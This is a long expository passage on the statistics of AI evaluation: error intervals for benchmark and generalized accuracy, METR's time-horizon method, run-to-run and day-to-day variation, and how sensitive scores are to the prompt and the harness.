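NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. The two can have the same estimate but need different intervals. The paper's 22 models answered questions from GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (a smaller MMLU in several languages).

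To see why, suppose a model has its own chance of success on each task. These chances vary between tasks with a variance of $\sigma^2_b$, and $\sigma^2_w$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. With $n$ tasks and $k$ runs of each, the error variance of generalized accuracy is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_b}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_w}{nk}$$

For benchmark accuracy, the first term disappears because the tasks are fixed.

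METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides realistic values. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third, and its results varied on the rest. If its chance on the varied third was 50%, then $\sigma^2_b$ is about 0.167 and $\sigma^2_w$ about 0.083. For 100 tasks of this kind, the standard errors in percentage points would be:

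| Runs per task | Error for these 100 tasks | Error for all similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.1 |

The usual formula for an error bar gives 5.0 for one run. NIST says of its own results that this formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Unlimited runs would reveal the model's exact accuracy on these 100 tasks, but they would reduce the uncertainty about other tasks by less than a fifth.

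Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. According to Messing, the intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer's command line, reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals are reasonable for the 89 tasks but too narrow for anyone who wants to know how well a model handles command-line work in general.

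The two BIG-Bench Hard problem sets on which models averaged about 83% show how the balance between the two variances affects planning. For a model that scored exactly 83% on both, the variances would add up to 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.141, on each set. With one run per question and the same number of questions, the standard error for generalized accuracy would therefore be the same. But results on "Formal Fallacies", the set about logical arguments, varied more between runs, so repeated runs would narrow its interval more. For "Penguins in a Table", the evaluator would gain more from writing new questions.

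NIST's results suggest some caution about using a balanced mix of easy and hard tasks to reduce the number needed. GPQA-Diamond's difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard its questions were for the 22 models. A mix that looks balanced to the person who wrote the questions may be quite unbalanced for a model.

### How precision grows with the number of tasks

With one right-or-wrong result per task and independently drawn tasks, the standard error of an accuracy $a$ is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. It is largest at 50%:

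| Tasks | Standard error | 95% interval around 50% | Standard error if tasks come in related groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 32% to 68% | 15.3 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 40% to 60% | 8.4 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 46% to 54% | 3.7 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 48% to 52% | 1.9 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. The law firm's score of 71% on 100 assignments has a standard error of 4.5 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 80%. The rival model's 66% is well inside that range, although comparing the two models assignment by assignment could be much more precise. The interval also doesn't account for how the score might vary with a different lawyer, prompt or day.

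The last column of the table covers tasks that share a source, such as questions about the same passage or bugs from the same program. Suppose the firm wrote its 100 assignments from ten case files, with ten assignments each. A model that misreads a file may fail most of the assignments that depend on it, so the ten results contain less information than ten unrelated ones would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

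$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho \qquad\qquad n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{D}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tasks from each source, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on two tasks from the same source. The standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$. With ten tasks per source and a correlation of 0.2, the value used for the table, $D$ is 2.8, so the firm's 100 assignments give about as much precision as 36 independent ones.

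Writing more assignments from the same files helps less and less. However many the firm writes, the effective number of assignments can't exceed the number of files divided by $\rho$, which is 10 / 0.2, or 50. A hundred assignments from a hundred different files would have an effective number of 100, twice the limit for these ten files.

This correction matters only if the sources represent a wider set. Someone who cares only about these ten clients can treat the files as fixed. Likewise, someone who only wants to know about the subjects MMLU covers, in the same proportions, can leave the differences between subjects out of the error.

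### Very small sets of tasks

The usual formula becomes unreliable when there are few tasks and the score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model solves 27 tasks out of 30, the formula gives an interval from 79% to 101%. If it solves all 30, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty.

Wilson's interval avoids both absurdities. It includes every true accuracy that the observed score $a$ wouldn't rule out at the chosen level of confidence:

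$$\frac{a+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

At 95% confidence ($z=1.96$), a score of 27 out of 30 gives a range from 74% to 97%. A model that succeeds on all $n$ tasks could still have a failure rate of up to about $3/n$ at the same confidence level, so 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with failing one task in ten.

Demonstrating high reliability therefore takes many tasks. A METR note from January 2026 estimated that finding the length of task on which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The $3/n$ rule gives the same number for a failure rate of 1%. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because if broken tasks held every model's score down to 98%, no model would appear to reach 99% on tasks of any length.

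Wilson's formula assumes independent tasks. If the tasks come from a handful of sources of similar size, it is safer to average the results within each source and treat those averages as the data. With five sources, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.78, because five averages give only a rough estimate of how much sources vary. Hierarchical Bayesian models are another option, but with so few sources their results depend heavily on the prior.

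### How METR samples its tasks

METR reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task on which the model would succeed half the time. The length is the time that a human expert needs. METR fits a curve to each model's results, in which the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

The horizon is $h$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and software can score them. METR normally runs each one six times.

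METR did not draw these tasks at random from a list of all such work. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228 as staff added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. METR acknowledges that it had no rigid selection criteria and that the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

The revision shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and only slightly to new testing software. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of horizons fell from 165 to 131 days.

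The new estimates mostly lie within the old 95% intervals. This offers limited reassurance because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while most of the old tasks were still in the suite. METR makes the same point about the doubling time.

METR calculates the intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates drawing a new test many times. Related tasks are grouped into families, about 80 according to 4o4-ai, a website that summarized METR's method. For each simulated test, the software draws families at random, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval. This method treats families, tasks and runs as random facets, so the interval describes something closer to generalized accuracy than to benchmark accuracy. But the software can draw only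 from tasks METR has collected, so the interval can't reflect kinds of work missing from the suite.

The family structure also affects the fit, because METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, according to its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The design effect would also make it equivalent to four if the correlation within the family were 0.2.

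Even 228 tasks can leave wide intervals, because tasks far from a model's horizon reveal little about where it lies. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that the interval depends largely on the tasks a model solves about half the time. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the older suite, the range where most of the progress of 2025 took place. The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, which helped to narrow the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 1.8–21 hours to 2.8–12 hours. A reply to the first post, apparently from METR's staff, conceded the shortage of long tasks but added that differences between models are generally still significant, since much of the uncertainty comes from the tasks they share.

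The lengths of the tasks are uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

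The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

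By spring 2026 the suite was running short of tasks long enough to measure the best models. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR staff couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities using 38 of their hardest software tasks. They judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate multi-week research projects, but they had to draw on other evidence, including the trend in earlier models and information from Anthropic.

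METR has since widened the range of tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some capabilities was still exponential, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

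## How much changes when the same test is run again?

If the law firm gave the model the same 100 assignments again five minutes later, the score would change mainly because of random variation between runs. If it waited three months, variation between occasions could also change the score.

Extra runs on one day average out only the luck. Let $\sigma^2_r$ be the variance of the total score between runs on the same occasion and $\sigma^2_o$ the variance between occasions. With $n_r$ runs on each of $n_o$ occasions, these two sources add an error variance of

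$$\frac{\sigma^2_o}{n_o}+\frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_o n_r}$$

A hundred runs on one Tuesday leave the first term as large as a single run does.

### Repeated runs under unchanged settings

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A model solves a problem if its code changes pass automated tests. They combined three models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. A developer who compares one run of an old model with one run of a new one could therefore report a gain of 2 or 3 points when the new model is no better.

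Results on individual tasks varied far more between runs than total scores did. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. Its total score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which implies a run-to-run variance of about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11, for a single task. The total variance of a right-or-wrong result at that success rate is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23, so roughly half of it came from chance differences between runs.

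Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so a small early difference can lead to a completely different solution.

### Variation at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token (a word or part of a word). In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, repeated runs differed even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and runs should in theory be identical. One model, Qwen3-32B, scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% at that setting with the same harness.

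Rounding is part of the cause. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, explains how this affects a model on a shared server. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how it carries out the sums. The same batch may always give the same result, but a user can't control which other requests arrive at the same time.

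These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case in which "have" was more likely than "know" in one run, by 46.65% to 46.64%, while "know" was ahead by almost six points in another. Once one word differs, a long chain of reasoning can end in a different answer.

Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature zero, using a common 16-bit number format, on 12 set-ups that differed in processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across the set-ups. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the four models' standard deviations were between 0.8 and 1.6 points. With a more precise 32-bit format, the variation almost disappeared. People who use a model through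 a provider's servers rarely choose the hardware or number format, so they may see such differences between runs or days.

Temperature zero can also change the score itself. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the software tasks in one harness at temperature 1, but only 20.4% at temperature zero. A tester who chooses zero to get stable results may measure something different from what people use.

### Variance between questions and between answers

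*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the total variance of a model's results into variance between tasks and variance between runs of the same task. These are $\sigma^2_b$ and $\sigma^2_w$ from the previous section, where the error variance of a model's score on $n$ tasks with $k$ runs each was $(\sigma^2_b+\sigma^2_w/k)/n$. For right-or-wrong results, a task the model solves with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$ between runs, and $\sigma^2_w$ is the average of these variances over all tasks.

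A paired comparison looks at the difference between two models on each task. Let $\sigma^2_d$ be the variance, across tasks, of the difference between their chances of success. The error variance of the difference between their scores is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A-\bar B)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_d+\frac{\sigma^2_{w,A}+\sigma^2_{w,B}}{k}\right)$$

If a task is equally hard for both models, its difficulty cancels in the difference between their scores and adds nothing to $\sigma^2_d$. Luck remains, because it affects each model's runs independently. In a paired comparison of similar models, luck is therefore often the larger source of error, and extra runs can reduce it.

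Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. The figures are rounded and apply to typical pairs of models:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
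| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing costs nothing if both models have answered the same questions and the tester has kept the individual results.

For MATH500, Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model. In paired comparisons, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much standard error as the variation among a model's answers to the same question. On SWE-bench Verified, where Wang compared two versions of a model that had started training from the same point, it contributed only about a sixth as much. Averaging 36 answers per question there would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of what it is with one answer.

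Whether luck or the questions cause more of the variation in scores depends on the models and their settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, luck caused more at a temperature of 0.8, and the questions caused more at 0.2. Averaging single answers can also be the wrong measure. On single answers, a model with a 60% chance of getting each question right scores far below one with a 90% chance, but both could approach 100% if users asked each question many times and took the most common answer.

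### Why repetition helped Wang but not Messing

Messing found that repeating questions was almost worthless on MMLU. For the same number of model calls, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on a D-study, which used the calls first for new questions and then for new prompt wordings.

The two findings are compatible. Wang compared similar models on the same questions, so most of the effect of question difficulty cancelled out and random variation between runs remained. Messing estimated the accuracy of one model at a time, so question difficulty still contributed to the error. The MMLU questions also required only the letter of the correct option, which leaves less room for variation between runs than a long programming task does.

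Wang and Messing also budgeted differently. Wang kept the same questions and collected more answers to each, while Messing's comparison fixed the total number of calls, so every repeat took the place of a new question. If repeats added no information, asking each question three times would cut the number of questions to a third and multiply the error by √3, or about 1.7. Messing's results roughly match this.

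In an invented example that shows both effects, two models each solve about 64% of tasks, with $\sigma^2_b=0.15$ and $\sigma^2_w=0.08$. Mostly the same tasks are hard for both models, so $\sigma^2_d$ is only 0.015.

| Design | Standard error of one model's score | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 2.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 500 tasks, 10 runs each | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |
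| 5,000 tasks, 1 run each | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |

Ten runs per task cut the error of the comparison by more than half, but the error of a single score by only about a sixth. If new tasks cost no more than repeats, they would be the better way to reduce both errors. When an evaluator has only 500 tasks, repeats are well worth running for a close comparison.

### Intervals from reruns alone

An interval calculated only from the spread between reruns leaves out $\sigma^2_b$. With 500 tasks and ten runs, this method gives the models in the example a standard error of 0.4 points, but the standard error when generalizing to similar tasks is 1.8 points.

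Wang gives an extreme case. Suppose 100 test questions have leaked, and two models were each trained on about half of them, chosen at random. Each model can answer only the questions it was trained on. If one was trained on 55 and the other on 50, the first will score higher on every rerun, even though it is no better at anything except these questions.

Besides Terminal-Bench 2.0, Messing lists several published evaluations whose confidence intervals reflect only the variation between reruns. They include two benchmarks of research work, MLE-bench and PaperBench, and the results of the testing company Vals.ai. OpenAI uses a similar method in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and acknowledges that the method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". SWE-bench and Tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, report no intervals.

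Messing re-examined the results of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. When Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and for differences between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16. These data therefore give little support for the exact order of neighbours, although overlap doesn't prove that two models are equally good.

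### Getting it right every time

An average score is a poor measure of consistency. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may fail on the same tasks every time, while the other fails on different tasks in each run. The law firm could avoid giving the first model the tasks it fails, but it would have to check everything the second one produced.

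*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models answer simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these results, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

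The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, which requires four correct answers to each of the four variants in a family, they averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only about 61% of families would have all 16 answers correct. The actual figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. Requiring four correct answers to the same question lowered the average only to 95.5%, so most of the fall came from requiring success on all four variants.

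The 14% shortfall is therefore only partly due to luck. Across the 18 models, about half of it came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions that a model got right in only some runs.

Small differences in accuracy became large when every answer had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on this stricter measure. Refusals, which counted as failures, account for 4.4 of those points.

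Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so these figures are not failure rates for easy questions in general. The questions weren't trivial for people either. Individual testers, working without calculators or web search, answered 91% of the original questions correctly.

### Testing on another day

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, compared runs on the same day with runs on different days. Five chatbot set-ups scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. The chatbots were giving opinions rather than solving tasks, so the results are most relevant to AI judges.

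Two scores from the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average for the Claude and Gemini models, and by 0.55 for Mistral. The average difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger between consecutive days. Much of that increase probably came from the item order, which changed daily but was the same for both runs each day. Over the next 24 days, the differences grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral.

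Sudden changes in the service had larger effects than gradual drift. On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat service. The chatbot's scores moved closer to zero, its stated confidence fell by about one point out of five, and both stayed there for the rest of the month. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 gave much more neutral scores. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different cut-off date for its training data and wrote longer comments. The chat screens showed little or no sign of these changes. A benchmark that used Mistral's chatbot as its judge would have applied different standards to models tested a few days before and after the switch, although the judge's name stayed the same.

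Results may depend on when a test is run, even if the model version is fixed. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no long-term drift in the 6,930 answers, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. The highest and lowest points of these rhythms differed by 14% of the scale.

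The rhythms would account for only about 2% of the variance in single answers, because the variance due to chance is about ten times as large in single answers as in averages of ten. But collecting hundreds of answers within an hour would average out the chance variation but not the effect of that hour. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that the rhythms may arise because providers save computing power when their servers are busy. Their study covers only one model and one problem, so it can't show how common such rhythms are.

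Server speed can affect scores when tasks have time limits. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that slow responses and repeated requests used up part of the time allowed on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Removing the limits on time and memory raised scores by 5 to 10 points. A model could therefore score lower when servers are busy, even if its answers were just as good.

Many day-to-day changes in results may be due to chance. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 100 everyday tasks in *GardenBench* and found that rankings changed from day to day. GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of GPT-5.5 on 17 August but behind on 23 and 26 August. The two models averaged 73% and 72%, respectively, and ordinary variation between runs could easily reverse a gap that small. One run per test day is not enough to tell whether the models changed or the difference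 was due to chance.

Outside information sometimes settles whether the model itself changed between runs. An earlier trial of GardenBench suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol had become worse in late July, and on 29 July OpenAI reported that it had changed the model after release. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models on the same prediction tasks for 18 months and traced a sharp change in their errors to an update on 20 November 2024.

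### Task or occasion?

Educational researchers met a similar problem in the school science tests described earlier, where the choice of tasks had appeared to be the main source of error. Children usually did each task only once. In 1997 Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel pointed out that some of the error attributed to tasks might therefore have come from the occasion. A child who did badly on the paper towels task on Monday might be weak at that kind of task, or might have done well on the same task on Thursday.

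A test on one occasion can't separate the person-by-task component from the person-by-task-by-occasion component, so the apparent estimate of $\sigma^2_{pt}$ is really an estimate of $\sigma^2_{pt}+\sigma^2_{pto}$. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because sorting tasks into similar groups and drawing some from each might reduce the first component but would not reduce day-to-day variation in a child's performance.

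In *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Ruiz-Primo and Wiley (1999) re-examined the data and found that both components were large. They had previously thought that notebooks could replace watching children at work but computer simulations could not. In the new analysis, observation, notebooks and simulations were equally interchangeable, but only to a limited extent, because children's performance changed so much between tasks and occasions.

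Most AI evaluations run each task only once per model, so they cannot separate luck from a model's lasting weakness at a task. Several runs on one day would separate the two, but they could not separate a lasting weakness from a temporary fault in the provider's service. If the fault lasted all day, ten runs could all fail in the same way.

The law firm could give the model each assignment three times on each of five days. Variation within a day would show the effect of luck, and any extra variation between days would show the effect of the occasion. If the firm used an AI judge, it should also save the first day's answers and have the judge mark them again on the last day. Since the answers would be the same, any change in the marks beyond the judge's usual variation would have to come from the judge.

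## How much do the prompt and the surrounding software matter?

To learn how much its instructions affected the score, the law firm would have to test several models on the same assignments with several wordings of those instructions. Repeating the test with the same wording can't show this. A new wording might raise or lower every model's score by the same amount, help some models more than others, or change the results on particular assignments.

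For model $p$, task $t$ and wording $w$, these effects have four variance components, because a wording can change a task for every model or for only one:

| Effect of the wording | Component | In the relative error? | In the absolute error? | Do more tasks reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models score higher or lower | $\sigma^2_w$ | No | Yes | No |
| Some models gain more than others | $\sigma^2_{pw}$ | Yes | Yes | No |
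| A task becomes easier or harder for all models | $\sigma^2_{tw}$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| One model does better or worse on one task | $\sigma^2_{ptw}$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If every model does all $n_t$ tasks under all $n_w$ wordings, the wordings add this to the relative error:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{pw}}{n_w}+\frac{\sigma^2_{ptw}}{n_t n_w}$$

The absolute error has two further terms, $\sigma^2_w/n_w$ and $\sigma^2_{tw}/(n_t n_w)$.

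Suppose $\sigma_{pw}$ is 2 points. If the firm compares two models under a single wording, this interaction gives the gap between them a standard deviation of 2√2, or 2.8 points, whether there are 100 assignments or 10,000. Using four wordings would halve that standard deviation. The firm could do this without more runs by using each wording for a quarter of the assignments, as long as both models get the same wording on each assignment.

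### From formatting to typos

Early studies found large effects. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues reported that formatting choices alone, such as spacing and capital letters, could change accuracy by up to 76 points. That was the largest gap they found, so it doesn't show the effect of a typical format change. In the same year, Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that the models' ranking depended on the prompt template. Messing cites both results as reasons to measure prompt effects.

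Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested whether newer models are still so sensitive. They altered questions from eight benchmarks in ways intended to leave the right answer unchanged. Their models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table shows how many points five of the models lost on the six multiple-choice benchmarks:

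| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Padding with spaces or symbols | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32b | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama3.1-70b | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the drop in score from the most harmful alteration of its kind, averaged over the benchmarks, so a typical alteration would lower scores less. Changes to words lowered the scores of all eight models by between 6.5 and 9.4 points, so most of the drop is common to all of them. Padding lowered the smallest Llama model's score by 21.6 points but GPT-5's by less than one, so it could easily change a ranking.

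GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and might have been less sensitive to word changes with more. But step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little. Three of the most harmful word changes lowered its score by an average of 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.4 points with it.

Among the six open-weight models, a single alteration changed the ranking in 63% of cases. Some of these changes may be minor, because a swap between two nearly equal models counts. With six models, one swap between neighbours leaves a rank correlation of 0.94, and three swaps (first with second, third with fourth, and fifth with sixth) leave 0.83. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave correlations of about 0.9 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the ranking much more, giving correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

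Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in a model's right-or-wrong results came from its result changing between versions of the same question. The share was about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. Wording accounts for at most these shares, because each model answered each version only once and some of the changes were due to chance.

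A score can also be stable when wording and luck account for a large share of the variance in results on individual questions. If a model gets 60% of questions right, that variance is 0.24. Suppose half of it comes from wording and luck, which affect each question independently. On 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of the score between wordings would be only √(0.12/1000), or 1.1 points.

### Prompts for creative work

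The prompt can matter more in open-ended work. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times per model. Software counted the ideas and scored their originality.

| Source of variance in a single response | Originality | Number of ideas |
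|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model-by-prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Runs of the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

Based on these shares, ranking the models by originality from one response to one prompt would have a generalizability coefficient of 0.64. More responses to the same prompt could never raise it above 0.77, but one response to each of ten prompts would raise it to 0.95. An evaluator who can collect ten responses per model should therefore spread them over ten prompts.

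This calculation treats the ten prompts as interchangeable, but they probably aren't. One told the model it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. The four minor variations, including a paraphrase and a version with typos, produced about the same originality as the basic prompt. Most of the 36% therefore came from prompts that asked for something different. Grok 4.1 ranked first with the "most creative person" prompt but as low as eleventh with others, while Gemini 3 Pro was always first or second. The study also covers only one object, a bottle, so it can't show how much the results depend on the choice of object.

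### Which prompts count as equivalent?

A poor prompt may not specify the task or the permitted answers. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten clear ones that stated both. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30% across the minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3% across the clear ones. The clear prompts mainly made results more consistent, and raised average accuracy by only about 3%.

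Part of the instability came from the scoring method. The software chose a label by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to each permitted label as its next word, rather than by reading a written answer. After a minimal prompt, it was often choosing between labels with probabilities below one in 100,000, because the model gave quite different text a much higher probability.

Clear instructions didn't always help, and on a set of news articles all the models did worse with them in some settings. Adding two worked examples for each possible answer helped most consistently. Pecher and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so the gap may be a different size in the best models.

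In Messing's MMLU study, the measured effect of prompt wording depended heavily on one prompt. Differences among four acceptable wordings explained 2.7% of the variance. Including a fifth, which omitted the answer format and led to cut-off answers, would have raised the prompt-related share to 70% for the same models and questions.

An invented example shows why a single wording has so much influence on the spread of scores. If four wordings give scores of 79, 80, 80 and 81%, their standard deviation is 0.8 points. A fifth score of 30% raises it to 22 points. If the fifth score is low because the model ran out of space before it answered, leaving it out is reasonable when the aim is to measure knowledge, since the model may still know the answer. But an evaluator who discards wordings because of their scores could make almost any test look insensitive to its prompt, so evaluators should set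 the rule for excluding wordings before they see the results.

Romanou and colleagues required that each alteration preserve the right answer and the information needed to find it. An AI judge checked 100 examples for each combination of benchmark and alteration, and three experts checked 35 for each of the riskier ones. The crucial information was still there in 99.8% of the judged cases. The requirement is a sensible first test, but Messing's fifth wording could pass it, since it kept the same question and answer.

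A second test is whether the scoring software can read the answers equally well under each wording. The evaluator can check this without looking at accuracy by counting the cut-off, missing and unreadable answers. If 1% of answers are unreadable under one wording and 40% under another, the two wordings aren't equivalent for that test.

The evaluator should also be equally willing to use any of the wordings as the only prompt. A plain request for uses for a bottle and the same request addressed to the world's most creative person would probably fail this test. The evaluator can also leave out each wording in turn and estimate the variance components again. If leaving out one wording removes most of the prompt variance, it is worth reading the answers to that prompt and reporting the result with and without it.

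The wordings tested can also be too similar. Messing used Claude Opus 4.6 to rephrase a single instruction, and therefore treats the resulting estimates of prompt sensitivity as a lower bound. Instructions written by different people would probably vary more. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases by an AI model may even make questions easier by standardizing the language.

Whether typos belong in the set depends on the universe of generalization. A firm whose lawyers type in a hurry should include them. If the firm's software instead fills in a fixed template, the firm should correct any typos in the template before the test.

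### The harness as a facet

An agent's harness is the same kind of facet as the prompt, and it can replace prompt wording in the formulas above. The harness supplies the tools and determines how much of the model's earlier work remains in its context and when the model has to stop.

The effect on success rates varies widely between studies. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses for the same model, and only the largest was clearly distinguishable from zero. But they tested only two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks, so they could easily have missed a difference of a few points. Token use differed far more, with one harness using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

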